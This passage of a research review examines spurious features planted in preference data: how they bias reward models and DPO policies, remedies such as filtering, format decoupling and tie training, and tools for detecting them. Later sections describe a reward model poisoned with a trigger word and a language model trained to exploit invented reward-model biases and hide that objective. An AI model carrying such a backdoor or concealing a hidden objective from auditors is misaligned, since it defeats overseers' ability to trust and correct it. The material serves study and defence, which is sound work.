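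A phrase added only to chosen responses also has an α of 1, but most of those pairs already have another explanation for the label. If the chosen response leads by 3 points on quality, the reward model already gives it a 95% chance of winning, so the training loss pushes the phrase's bonus up with a strength of only 0.05. In a pair with identical content, the model starts at 50% and the push is 0.5. The push shrinks in both cases as the bonus grows. If the quality lead stays fixed, reaching a bonus of 2 takes about 16 times as many updates from pairs with the 3-point lead as from pairs with identical content.

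This advantage appears only once the reward model has learned something about quality. At the start of training it can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so both kinds of pair produce equally strong updates. But responses with different content also differ in thousands of other ways, and the model can fit the label by changing how it scores any of them. When the content is identical, most of those differences cancel.

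The 1,002 planted list pairs also contain an estimated 1.9 times as much evidence for a list bonus as all the natural list pairs in UltraFeedback would if the natural responses were evenly matched in quality and had independent formats. Under those assumptions, natural lists would provide about 0.005 units of information about the label per pair, averaged over the dataset. The planted list pairs provide 0.69 units each, or about 0.0095 averaged over the whole mixture.

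Pairs with identical content can remove a bias as efficiently as they create one. If they were labeled as ties, they would counteract the bonus for formatting, as RRM's ties do for its planted phrase. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues analyze how individual ties change a model's reliance on spurious features and select the ties with the most useful influence. An experimenter who can make matched pairs to plant a bias could relabel the same pairs as ties to remove it.

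### How the bias reached the policy

Zhang and colleagues first tested best-of-n with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting. They sampled up to 256 responses per prompt and used the reward model trained on both kinds of planted pair to select one. As the number of samples grew, the share of selected responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

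Those increases are small for such a large sample. In the RRM test, the experimenters added the phrase to responses at random, so a strongly biased model could almost always choose a response containing it. Here the language model decided when to use formatting. It may have put lists in nearly all of its responses to some prompts and almost none to others, leaving the reward model few chances to choose between formatted and unformatted responses. The two kinds of response also differ in quality, and a large difference can outweigh the bonus for formatting.

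They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), sampling five responses per prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and training the policy to prefer the best to the worst. All four reward models increased the policy's use of bold type and lists, including the one with no planted pairs. Planting made the increase larger, but removing formatted examples from the reward model's training data didn't prevent it.

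The effect is clearer in a policy that rarely used bold type to begin with. For this experiment the team started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used the reward model with both formats planted. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses in each of three rounds, whereas offline DPO uses a single set. The last column is the author's own calculation:

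| Policy | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists | Increase in the odds of bold type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.37% | 27.0% | none |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 12 times |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 79 times |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 99 times |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger effect of PPO and iterative DPO to exploration, in which the policy tries new responses and learns which ones the reward model scores highly. Their version of iterative DPO also resets the reference model each round, so the penalty for drift is measured from the latest policy. The same bonus can then multiply the odds of bold type again in each round.

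No run in this comparison used a reward model trained without planted pairs, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from planting. The closest substitute is a published RLHFlow policy with the same starting model, code and iterative DPO settings, but its reward model was trained on more preference data and without these planted pairs. Bold type appeared in 41.5% of its responses and lists in 48.7%. Natural bias can evidently produce even more bold type than planting did here, although the larger dataset may have affected the result in other ways.

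### Filtering, format decoupling and DIR

The simplest remedy is to delete every training pair in which either response contains bold type or a list. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a method of their own, which Li and colleagues later called format decoupling. It follows ODIN in giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. The loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss on (quality score + format score) + λ × (|ρ(quality score, count)| − ρ(format score, count)).

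The count is the number of bold words or list items in a response, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Training therefore keeps the quality score uncorrelated with formatting and makes the format score follow it. On a planted pair, the format score can explain the whole label while the quality scores stay equal. Developers discard the format score after training. (The paper states that evaluation uses only the format score, presumably a slip.)

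The correlation is unstable when few responses in a batch contain the format. With λ at 0.1, correcting for bold type alone lowered average accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench from 84.5% to 76.1%. The team then grouped the training pairs by whether they contained bold type and skipped the correlation term in batches without any. Accuracy recovered to 85.6%, and the bold version's win rate was still only 54.5%. A penalty on a rare feature can do more damage than the bias itself unless its design accounts for how rare the feature is.

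Li and colleagues added DIR, which trains the reward model so that a small classifier can't recover the bias label from its internal representation. The table gives all the results, with RewardBench accuracy in the last four columns:

| Method | Bold wins | List wins | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
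| Filtering | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Format decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

All three remedies brought the win rates close to 50%, and the differences among them are too small to rank the methods. Two runs of what appears to be the same filtering procedure differ by more. The win rate for bold type was 49.0% with the filtered reward model in this table and 57.5% with the one trained with no added pairs in the planting experiment.

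The accuracy figures call for more caution. Li and colleagues present the comparison as using one setup, but their figures for the first three methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last digit. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhang and colleagues used the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a rerun would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers. Only the DIR row appears to be new. DIR's lead over format decoupling (7.3 points on Chat Hard and 6.7 on Safety) may therefore come partly or entirely from the newer base model. Training a standard reward model from Llama-3.1 on the same data would settle this. DIR also scored 5.3 points below the standard model on Chat, a drop almost as large as filtering's.

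All three methods tested are informed rather than blind, because someone has to specify the format to delete, count or label. The planted pairs may be an easy target for a blind method too, since ignoring them adds little to a reward model's loss. A model that scores the two versions equally has a loss of 0.69 on each planted pair, but this adds only about 0.014 to the average over the whole dataset. A modest penalty on formatting, or on the amount of information the model stores, could outweigh the small gain from fitting the planted pairs.

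### Why filtering cost accuracy

Filtering lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on Chat, 7.0 on Chat Hard, 7.6 on Safety and 3.7 on Reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost data, since filtering deleted 57% of the pairs. Most of the deleted pairs were ordinary, because planted pairs made up only about 2% of the mixture.

Lists account for nearly all the deletions. Assuming formats are independent, the UltraFeedback rates above imply that about 53% of pairs have a list in at least one response, but only about 6% have bold type. If the team had planted only bold type, filtering would probably have deleted few pairs. Filtering out a stock phrase that never occurs naturally would delete only the planted pairs.

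The smaller dataset may not be the only cause of the loss. People use lists for particular kinds of answer, such as instructions and comparisons, so the filter also changes which tasks the reward model learns from. Deleting 57% of the pairs at random would show how much of the loss comes from size alone, but the paper reports no such test.

### Where a 50% win rate is the wrong target

Because the experimenters made up the labels on the planted pairs, the correct bonus for formatting in those pairs is zero. Nobody knows the correct bonus for natural formatting, and it probably depends on the prompt, since a list helps in assembly instructions but is out of place in a condolence letter. The removal experiments mix the two cases because Zhang and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's natural formatting in the training data. A method that brings the win rate to 50% has removed the planted preference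 along with any justified preference for formatting that the reward model learned from the rest of the data.

Natural formatting probably contributed to the initial bias as well. With the same planted percentages, the list version won 80.0% of the time when the base data had no formatting and 92.5% when it had natural formatting. No run used natural formatting without planted pairs, so we can't tell how much of the removed bias came from natural formatting.

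The accuracy figures can't show whether the remedies removed something useful, because Zhang and colleagues excluded RewardBench pairs in which only one response has the format. The exclusion keeps formatting bias from affecting the scores, but it also removes the pairs where a justified preference for formatting would help. Before the exclusion, only the better response had a list in 3.7% of Chat pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.6%. In Safety, the figures were 3.7% and 8.4%, perhaps because a harmful answer often lists steps while a refusal is a short paragraph. Without the exclusion, a reward model that favored lists would gain accuracy on Chat and lose it on Safety.

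Even with identical wording, the two versions of a response may not be equally good. Removing bold type leaves the text readable, but removing list markers can run separate items together. Experimenters could learn more by asking people to compare the formatted and plain versions for different kinds of prompt, then planting false preferences among their answers. A good debiasing method should restore the formatted version's win rates from the human comparisons, which might be 80% for instructions and 30% for letters.

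## Planted features when there is no separate reward model

In most of the experiments so far, a planted feature first biased a reward model and reached a policy only if someone then trained one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two steps. As the first section noted, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength τ multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ), up to a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how to turn this around and recover the reward from the policy:

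reward = τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. DPO therefore puts the rest, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, calls this a mapping between policies and reward functions. A planted phrase therefore affects the policy directly. Any bonus the policy learns for the phrase has, by definition, already multiplied the phrase's odds. With a separate reward model, the odds change by the full amount only if the later policy training reaches its optimum.

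### Nine planted patterns and three ways of fine-tuning

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation). SFT trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses and never uses the rejected ones. KTO uses both, but labels each response as good or bad on its own instead of comparing pairs.

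The researchers used three tasks: questions about a passage, school arithmetic problems, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Six of the nine planted patterns add a superficial cue to the correct responses, such as a date, a particular word, or a fixed word at the end of every sentence. The other three narrow the data. In one, called omission, every affected chosen response is "no answer". In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lies between 1 and 5, which the researchers achieved by changing the questions, for example by adding an instruction to divide the result by 20.

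Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the pairs. For the added cues, the affected chosen responses always have the cue and the rejected ones never do, so α is 1 and only γ changes. This change should affect SFT and DPO differently, because SFT copies how often a cue appears in chosen responses, while DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. At SFT's optimum, a cue in 10% of chosen responses appears in about 10% of the output. DPO's ideal bonus for the cue is infinite at both rates because α is 1.

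The team trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on broader data than the training set. These are average accuracies at 10% and then 90%:

| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, particular words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
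| Passage, particular words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passage, dates | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passage, omission | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Constraints, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In the two remaining constraint tasks, SFT scored zero and KTO below 1% at both rates, so they say little about robustness.

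Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference-based training is robust in arithmetic and more vulnerable in questions about a passage, where SFT does better. The accuracy levels support this in most rows, but the same gaps are already present at 10%. Judged by the change from 10% to 90%, DPO was the most robust on passages too. Its largest drop in any task was 3.0 points, compared with 35.7 for SFT and 10.7 for KTO. KTO's average also includes a much larger drop in one model. Under omission, the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the largest fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%.

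DPO may have seemed stable because it changed the models very little. It made one pass over the data with a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT made three passes at 0.00002. Seven of DPO's eight average accuracies on passages lie between 30.1% and 31.1%, whatever the pattern and rate, as we would expect if training had barely changed the models. We can't confirm this explanation because the paper has no results for the models before fine-tuning or after training on clean data.

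Some of the cues were also too common to do much harm. The arithmetic cue words were "the", "number" and "in", and almost any written solution contains at least one of them, so a model could learn to reward these words without changing how it writes.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya and colleagues control the correlation more closely and derive what DPO should learn from it. In the first section, their approximate solution gave a marker a bonus of 2(2α − 1), leaving out any correlation between the marker and quality. The full solution includes it. For each pair, let q be the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, and s the difference in the marker. With one feature of each kind, their result reduces to

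bonus = 2 × [avg(q²) × avg(s) − avg(qs) × avg(q)] / [avg(q²) × avg(s²) − avg(qs)²].

A bonus can therefore arise in two ways. With mean bias, the marker is more common in chosen responses, so avg(s) isn't zero. With leakage, the marker varies with quality, so avg(qs) isn't zero, which can happen even when the marker is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. If the marker accompanies higher quality but responses with it aren't chosen more often, the fitted bonus is negative.

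Their Theorem 4.1 states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either condition holds, even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that no feature is redundant, and that score differences stay small.

By the paper's own calculation, the two terms cancel whenever people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule on quality alone, so cancellation is not the rare coincidence that the word "generically" implies. Suppose avg(q²) and avg(s²) are both 1, avg(qs) is 0.5, and people give quality a weight of 0.4. For small score differences, avg(q) is then 0.2 and avg(s) is 0.1, so the numerator is 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0. The marker predicts the label only because it accompanies quality, so a policy that can measure quality fully gains nothing from using it.

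This exception does not apply to a marker planted after labelling, because the marker gives information about the label that quality does not. The theorem therefore fits planted features well. It fits a natural feature only if annotators respond to the feature itself, or if the model's other features miss part of the quality that annotators see.

The neural network experiment appears to be a case of missing quality. Its ordinary features are noisy readings of a hidden quality score, while one spurious feature tracks that score almost exactly. When the team reversed the correlation at test time, ordinary training gave about 25% accuracy, well below chance, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

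### How a tie pulls the bonus towards zero

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. The loss function stays the same.

Suppose a policy's implicit reward gives the marker a bonus of 2, as in the RRM example. The marked answer then has an 88% chance of being preferred over an otherwise identical one. If the random label favors the marked answer, the loss pushes the bonus up with a strength of 0.12, and if it favors the other answer, the loss pushes the bonus down with a strength of 0.88. Each happens half the time, so the average push is 0.38 downwards, the same as from one of RRM's pairs with a 50% label. Quality is equal in both answers and cancels, so the loss doesn't directly push its weight.

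The average downward push for a bonus b is ½ tanh(b/2), which is 0.23 at b = 1, 0.12 at b = 0.5, and zero at b = 0. If the bonus is negative, the push raises it.

A tie on its own would take the bonus all the way to zero, but the original pairs keep pulling it back up. Suppose there are 1,000 marked pairs with α = 0.8 and evenly matched responses. Ties that differ only in the marker act like extra marked pairs with α = 0.5, so the formula from the first section gives the new bonus:

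| Ties added | Marker on the winner, all marked pairs | Ideal bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 300 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 9,000 | 53% | 0.12 |

The first few hundred ties help the most. Moya and colleagues prove a matching result for several features at once (Theorem 6.2), with the added assumption that the ties don't strengthen the remaining pull towards the spurious features by changing how the features interact in the solution. This assumption holds automatically when a single marker is uncorrelated with quality. Otherwise, a developer can't easily check whether the data satisfy it.

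*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) compares ties with pairs in which the better response lacks the marker. These pairs push harder than ties, with a strength of up to 0.88 in the example above, but they have no natural stopping point and can leave the model averse to the marker. Building them also requires someone to identify the marker first.

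### Hotels and emojis

To test ties on a language model, Moya and colleagues generated 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend the better hotel in each pair. Price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determine which hotel is better. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, don't affect quality but have a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data. They tested the model with that correlation kept, removed and reversed.

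Ties made up 30% of the training data in every row but the first. High-contrast ties pair two hotels of nearly equal quality, giving one the best irrelevant details and the other the worst. In low-contrast ties, the irrelevant details follow quality as usual, so they hardly differ.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
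| One tie in ten high-contrast | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| One tie in four high-contrast | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

A separate sweep over five random seeds confirms that even a small share of ties helps considerably. With the correlation reversed, accuracy rose from 64.1% to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% at 50%. The tie-trained models saw more data, but Thornley and colleagues point out that low-contrast ties add just as much data and help less.

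High-contrast ties beat low-contrast ones by almost 10 points in the reversed test but by only 1 point in the test with no correlation. The reversed test probably makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. In that test, two hotels of similar quality also have similar irrelevant details, so a small leftover weight on those details narrows the score difference without changing which hotel wins. Without the correlation, two similar hotels can have very different lobbies, and the same small weight flips the choice. The 82.9% in the test with no correlation suggests the model still relies somewhat on the irrelevant details.

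In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues repeated the hotel test and added a second test that more closely resembles the planted phrases. They took response pairs in which the safe response always wins and inserted the same emoji a varying number of times, usually more often in the safe response. At test time, the safe response usually had fewer emojis. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

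When they could include only some of the ties, they kept those with the largest score differences, which have the strongest effect on training. With 500 ties, this gave 68.4% accuracy on the reversed emoji test, compared with 59.3% for ties picked at random. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. The lower emoji accuracy shows that even well-chosen ties can leave many errors, though some of these may come from the difficulty of judging safety.

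### Whether someone has to know the marker

Tie training, as tested in both language model tasks, is an informed method, because the experimenters built the ties by changing the attributes they had planted. It looks like a blind method because the training loss needs no label for the marker.

Thornley and colleagues argue that using tied pairs can also work on features nobody has thought of, if some of the pairs happen to differ in them. They suggest collecting pairs that annotators call equally good, which they believe some companies now throw away. They also suggest having a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and then having people or models check the result.

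How well this works depends on how often the ties differ in the marker. For a marker uncorrelated with quality, the approximate solution of Moya and colleagues gives

share of the bonus left = (1 − t)γ / [(1 − t)γ + tg],

where t is the share of ties in the training data and g is the share of ties with the marker on exactly one response. Here is the result for γ = 40% and t = 30%, by the author's own arithmetic:

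| How the ties were made | g | Bonus left |
|---|---|---|
| Every tie built around the marker | 100% | 48% |
| Marker as common in ties as in other pairs | 40% | 70% |
| Marker in one tie out of 100 | 1% | 99% |
| Marker never in a tie | 0% | 100% |

Blind ties therefore do little against a rare stock phrase unless the experimenter also plants the phrase in the ties. They should do better against length, because two responses that people consider equally good nearly always differ in length. A planted test could easily understate how useful blind ties are in practice, or overstate it if the experimenter uses informed ties.

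Annotators can also pass their own bias on to the ties. If they tend to overrate long answers, they will call some pairs equal when the long answer is slightly worse. A reader of the post by Thornley and colleagues raised a similar worry about judges whose quick and careful assessments share the same errors. The reply conceded that ties can't correct errors that the careful assessment misses. RRM doesn't need these judgments because it uses responses to other prompts as its ties. Moya and colleagues mention cross-prompt pairs as an option when the marker is unknown, but they don't test it.

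### Ranking pairs and writing responses

Because DPO's policy is also its reward model, researchers can test it in two ways. They can rank fixed responses by its implicit reward, as in the earlier accuracy tests, or count how often the marker appears in the responses it generates. The two tests can give very different results for the same policy.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and training raises the probability of a stock phrase from one in ten billion to one in a million. The implicit reward then includes a bonus of 0.1 × log(10,000) = 0.92 for the phrase, enough to flip many close pairs in a ranking test. Yet someone reading a thousand of the policy's responses would almost certainly never see the phrase. If a phrase already opened 10% of responses, a bonus of only 0.1 would multiply its odds by 2.7, and it would then open 23% of responses. This bonus would barely change the results of a ranking test,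 because it flips only pairs where fewer than 52.5% of people prefer the better response.

The experiments in this section mostly don't measure how often the trained policy produces the planted feature in its own responses. The emoji test ranks fixed responses. The hotel test measures a choice the policy makes, but with only two options it is close to a ranking test. Shuieh and colleagues had their models write answers but scored them only for correctness, so a model that put an irrelevant date in every answer would score just as well if the answers stayed correct. Counting the dates would have shown whether the DPO-trained models had avoided learning the cue or had learned it without becoming less accurate.

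It is also unclear whether a DPO policy learns a planted feature more or less strongly than a separate reward model would. The two behave alike in the linear theory of Moya and colleagues, as the first section noted. For real language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* listed as an open question how DPO compares with using an explicit reward on unfamiliar data. Training both on the same planted pairs would be a direct way to find out, but none of these language model experiments did so.

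## Whether planted features are easier to detect than natural ones

Informed debiasing methods need someone to name the feature, and tie training works best when someone builds the ties around it. Detection, which here means finding a feature without being told what it is, would let researchers go on to use any of these methods on an unknown bias in a reward model. Researchers can test a detection tool on a planted feature because they know what it should find. But planting may also leave signs that natural biases lack, and a tool that relies on those signs would miss those biases.

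### A planted trigger and two ordinary weaknesses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing planted and natural features in reward models. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing which response was better. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrased the parts of both responses that most affected the scores, for up to 15 rounds, stopping as soon as the ranking flipped. Another method appended a stock warning to the better response and a stock endorsement to the worse one. They tried both methods on three ordinary reward models and on Poisoned-Reward-7B, a publicly released model in which other researchers had planted a trigger word. They also tested the trigger on that model.

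These models' errors on paraphrases and appended phrases stand in for natural biases because nobody trained the models to make them, although the appended phrases are as artificial as any planted marker.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the trigger reversed 92.5% of the rankings that the poisoned model had got right (1,580 of about 1,709 pairs). Paraphrases reversed 30.7% and appended phrases 26.6%, even though the researchers fitted each paraphrase to its pair and tried up to five combinations of phrases. Like the concepts planted in reviews, the trigger word is in the prompt, which both responses share, so a fixed bonus for it would cancel out. The model must instead have learned to judge responses differently when the word is present, and if it reverses its preferences, it would get clear cases wrong as well as close ones.

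The 92.5% measures how strongly the trigger acts, not how easily someone who doesn't know the trigger could find it. Without the trigger, the poisoned model ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly, the best result of the four models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no reason for suspicion.

### Detection with a sparse autoencoder

The detector works on the reward model's internal representation. For each token of a response (a word or part of a word), a middle layer of the model produces a long vector in which any one number mixes many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this vector as a longer list of features, here 16,384 of them, most of which are zero at any moment. Its training minimises

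loss = reconstruction error + λ × total size of the features.

Penalising reconstruction error keeps enough information in the features to rebuild the original vector. The sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero, so each active one tends to stand for a single recognisable property.

The researchers averaged each feature over a response and took the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair. For each kind of disturbance, they then trained a small classifier on these differences to tell disturbed pairs from undisturbed ones. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the raw vectors.

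A detector of this kind needs labeled examples of the disturbance. It can recognise a pair that contains a familiar trigger, but a developer can't use it to discover that the model has a trigger in the first place. The researchers leave detection without such prior knowledge to future work.

These are the results for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF. The last three columns show how many of the reversed rankings each repair restored:

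| Disturbance | Rankings reversed | Detection, raw vectors | Detection, sparse features | Steering | Steering random features | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 30.7% | 51.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 26.6% |
| Appended phrases | 26.6% | 73.6% | 98.2% | 50.4% | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| Planted trigger | 92.5% | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% |

The planted trigger was no easier to detect than a paraphrase. On the three ordinary reward models, detection accuracy was between 92.1% and 94.9% for paraphrases and between 93.9% and 95.5% for appended phrases, so those models' weaknesses were about as detectable as the planted one. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, detection accuracy in the poisoned model was slightly higher for the trigger (99.3%) than for paraphrases (95.6%).

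Even 92.7% accuracy would produce many false alarms in practice. If the detector errs equally often on pairs with and without the trigger, and one pair in a thousand contains it, only about one in 80 flagged pairs would actually contain the trigger (author's calculation). A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss some triggers.

The comparison with raw vectors may also overstate the advantage of the sparse features. The researchers averaged the raw vectors over the whole response, which dilutes any signal confined to a single token. The autoencoder processes each token before the averaging, so part of its advantage could come from the order of these steps.

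### Why the trigger was easier to repair

Steering suppresses the 200 features that the disturbance raises most. This restored 95.1% of the rankings that the trigger had reversed, while suppressing 200 random features restored 14.1%. The trigger's effect evidently runs through a small set of features that the method can locate.

For paraphrases, the selected features did hardly better than random ones. The paraphrasing stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, so the two scores were probably still close, and almost any change to the model could flip some pairs back. The classifier could therefore detect paraphrased pairs, but the features that the paraphrases raised most did not help identify the cause of the error. On the three ordinary models, steering restored between 25.5% and 44.0% of paraphrased pairs.

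Residual correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned correction to each response's reward, based on the response's features. It did very well on appended phrases, which differ between the two responses, but badly on the trigger, probably because the trigger changes the features of both responses in much the same way, so most of the correction cancels out. Steering changes the representation before the model finishes computing the reward, so it can remove the trigger's effect.

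On TruthfulQA, residual correction restored 91.5% of the triggered rankings. But the better answers there come from the dataset and the worse ones from Llama models, so the correction could succeed just by learning to tell the two sources apart.

The detector probably also owed some of its accuracy to recognising GPT-4o's style. When a detector trained on GPT-4o's paraphrases for one of the ordinary models was tested on Claude's paraphrases instead, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. Even this test of an ordinary weakness therefore probably contained an artificial clue.

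The detector's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the appended phrases were new and used a different vocabulary. The chance that it ranks a random disturbed pair above a random undisturbed one fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%, so a new cutoff would recover most of the lost accuracy.

### Planted tokens and blurred backgrounds

Researchers had already used planted signals to test explanations of text and image classifiers. Salience methods highlight the words in an input that most influenced a classifier's decision, so they might reveal a shortcut. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that act as shortcuts to the label. A faithful method should highlight these tokens. They tested many configurations of the four most popular methods, and some that others had dismissed as inferior revealed the shortcuts better than the recommended ones.

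Such a test shows whether a method highlights the right token, but not whether a person would notice it. The experimenter knows which token to look for, while a developer has to spot the pattern among thousands of highlighted words.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether three kinds of explanation could help developers detect signals planted in image data. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that mattered, concept activation measures how much the model uses a concept that a person has specified, and training point ranking lists the training examples behind a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know what the planted signal was, and the hardest signals to detect were ones that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also gave false alarms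 for models that didn't rely on a planted signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its title suggests that some explanations may be effective. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation, designed for signals the user doesn't know in advance.

Much of the later work on language models is about how a model changed during training, so a tool can start by comparing the model with an earlier version and looking for what is new.

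### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To test detection tools, researchers often train a language model to have a known odd behavior and call the result a model organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, including some trained on false facts and others on bad medical advice.

They ran each new model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, subtracted the original's internal vectors from the new model's at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. A tool then translated the average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were about cooking. They also added the difference to the new model's internal vectors while it wrote, which pushed its output towards the subject of its training.

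The team then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. With the results and five rounds of questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 rounds of questions. An agent that had the results but couldn't question the models did so in 82%.

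Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, they removed the average difference from the internal vectors of three models. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

Broad training, such as the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. The narrow subject a model organism had been trained on was still easy to identify when the team compared the model with the version from before its chat training, even though the difference also included everything the model had learned about being an assistant. This is a strong reason not to treat success on model organisms as evidence about natural biases.

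Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. The team mixed a fixed set of 40,000 documents about false facts with up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding only 4,000 reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. In one of the three models, the trace fell to the background level with 4,000 unrelated documents, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

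By this standard, reward model experiments already dilute their planted features heavily. At the strongest dilution that Minder and colleagues tried, a third of the documents were still about the planted subject. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, there was at most about one planted list pair for every 71 other pairs. The phrase that Yang and colleagues used to test CausalRM is an exception, because it began 80% of the assistant's messages in the starting model's training data. If traces in reward models behave the same way, a tool should find that phrase more easily than the planted lists. This is a guess, because Minder and colleagues didn't examine any reward models.

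A different tool can still find traces that mixing seems to have removed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token, and counts which tokens the new model most often makes more likely across many unrelated texts. A small but consistent shift towards "cake" can show up in this count even if the model never writes the word. On model organisms with the same range of mixtures, this method found more relevant tokens than the one from Minder and colleagues at every mixing ratio, and it led the agent to better answers.

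### Fifty-two invented reward model biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted beliefs about 52 invented reward model biases in a language model and trained it to exploit them. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and penalise a particular construction in the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned.

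Teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. The teams could succeed by recognising the general goal of pleasing reward models, which is much easier than listing 52 separate biases.

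Kocher and colleagues later applied their method to an open replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Without asking any targeted questions, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, and "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" ranked near the top. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual passages brought up color words, which match an invented bias about colors in Spanish responses.

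The token "Kotlin" narrows the search, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about reward models, such as which construction they respond to and whether they reward or penalise it. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them, and general words such as "math" and "Tech" could match something on such a long list by chance. Running the same comparison with 52 invented biases that nobody had planted would show how often this happens.

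The most prominent tokens were variants of "AI", which reflect the theme that all the biases share. Reward models' training data has no such theme. A natural preference for lists comes from ordinary response pairs about thousands of subjects, and the reward model has probably never been trained on a description of it. A reward model also returns a number, so auditors can't question it about its preferences or look for them in its writing. For both reasons, the success of these audits is weak evidence that similar tools would find natural biases in reward models.

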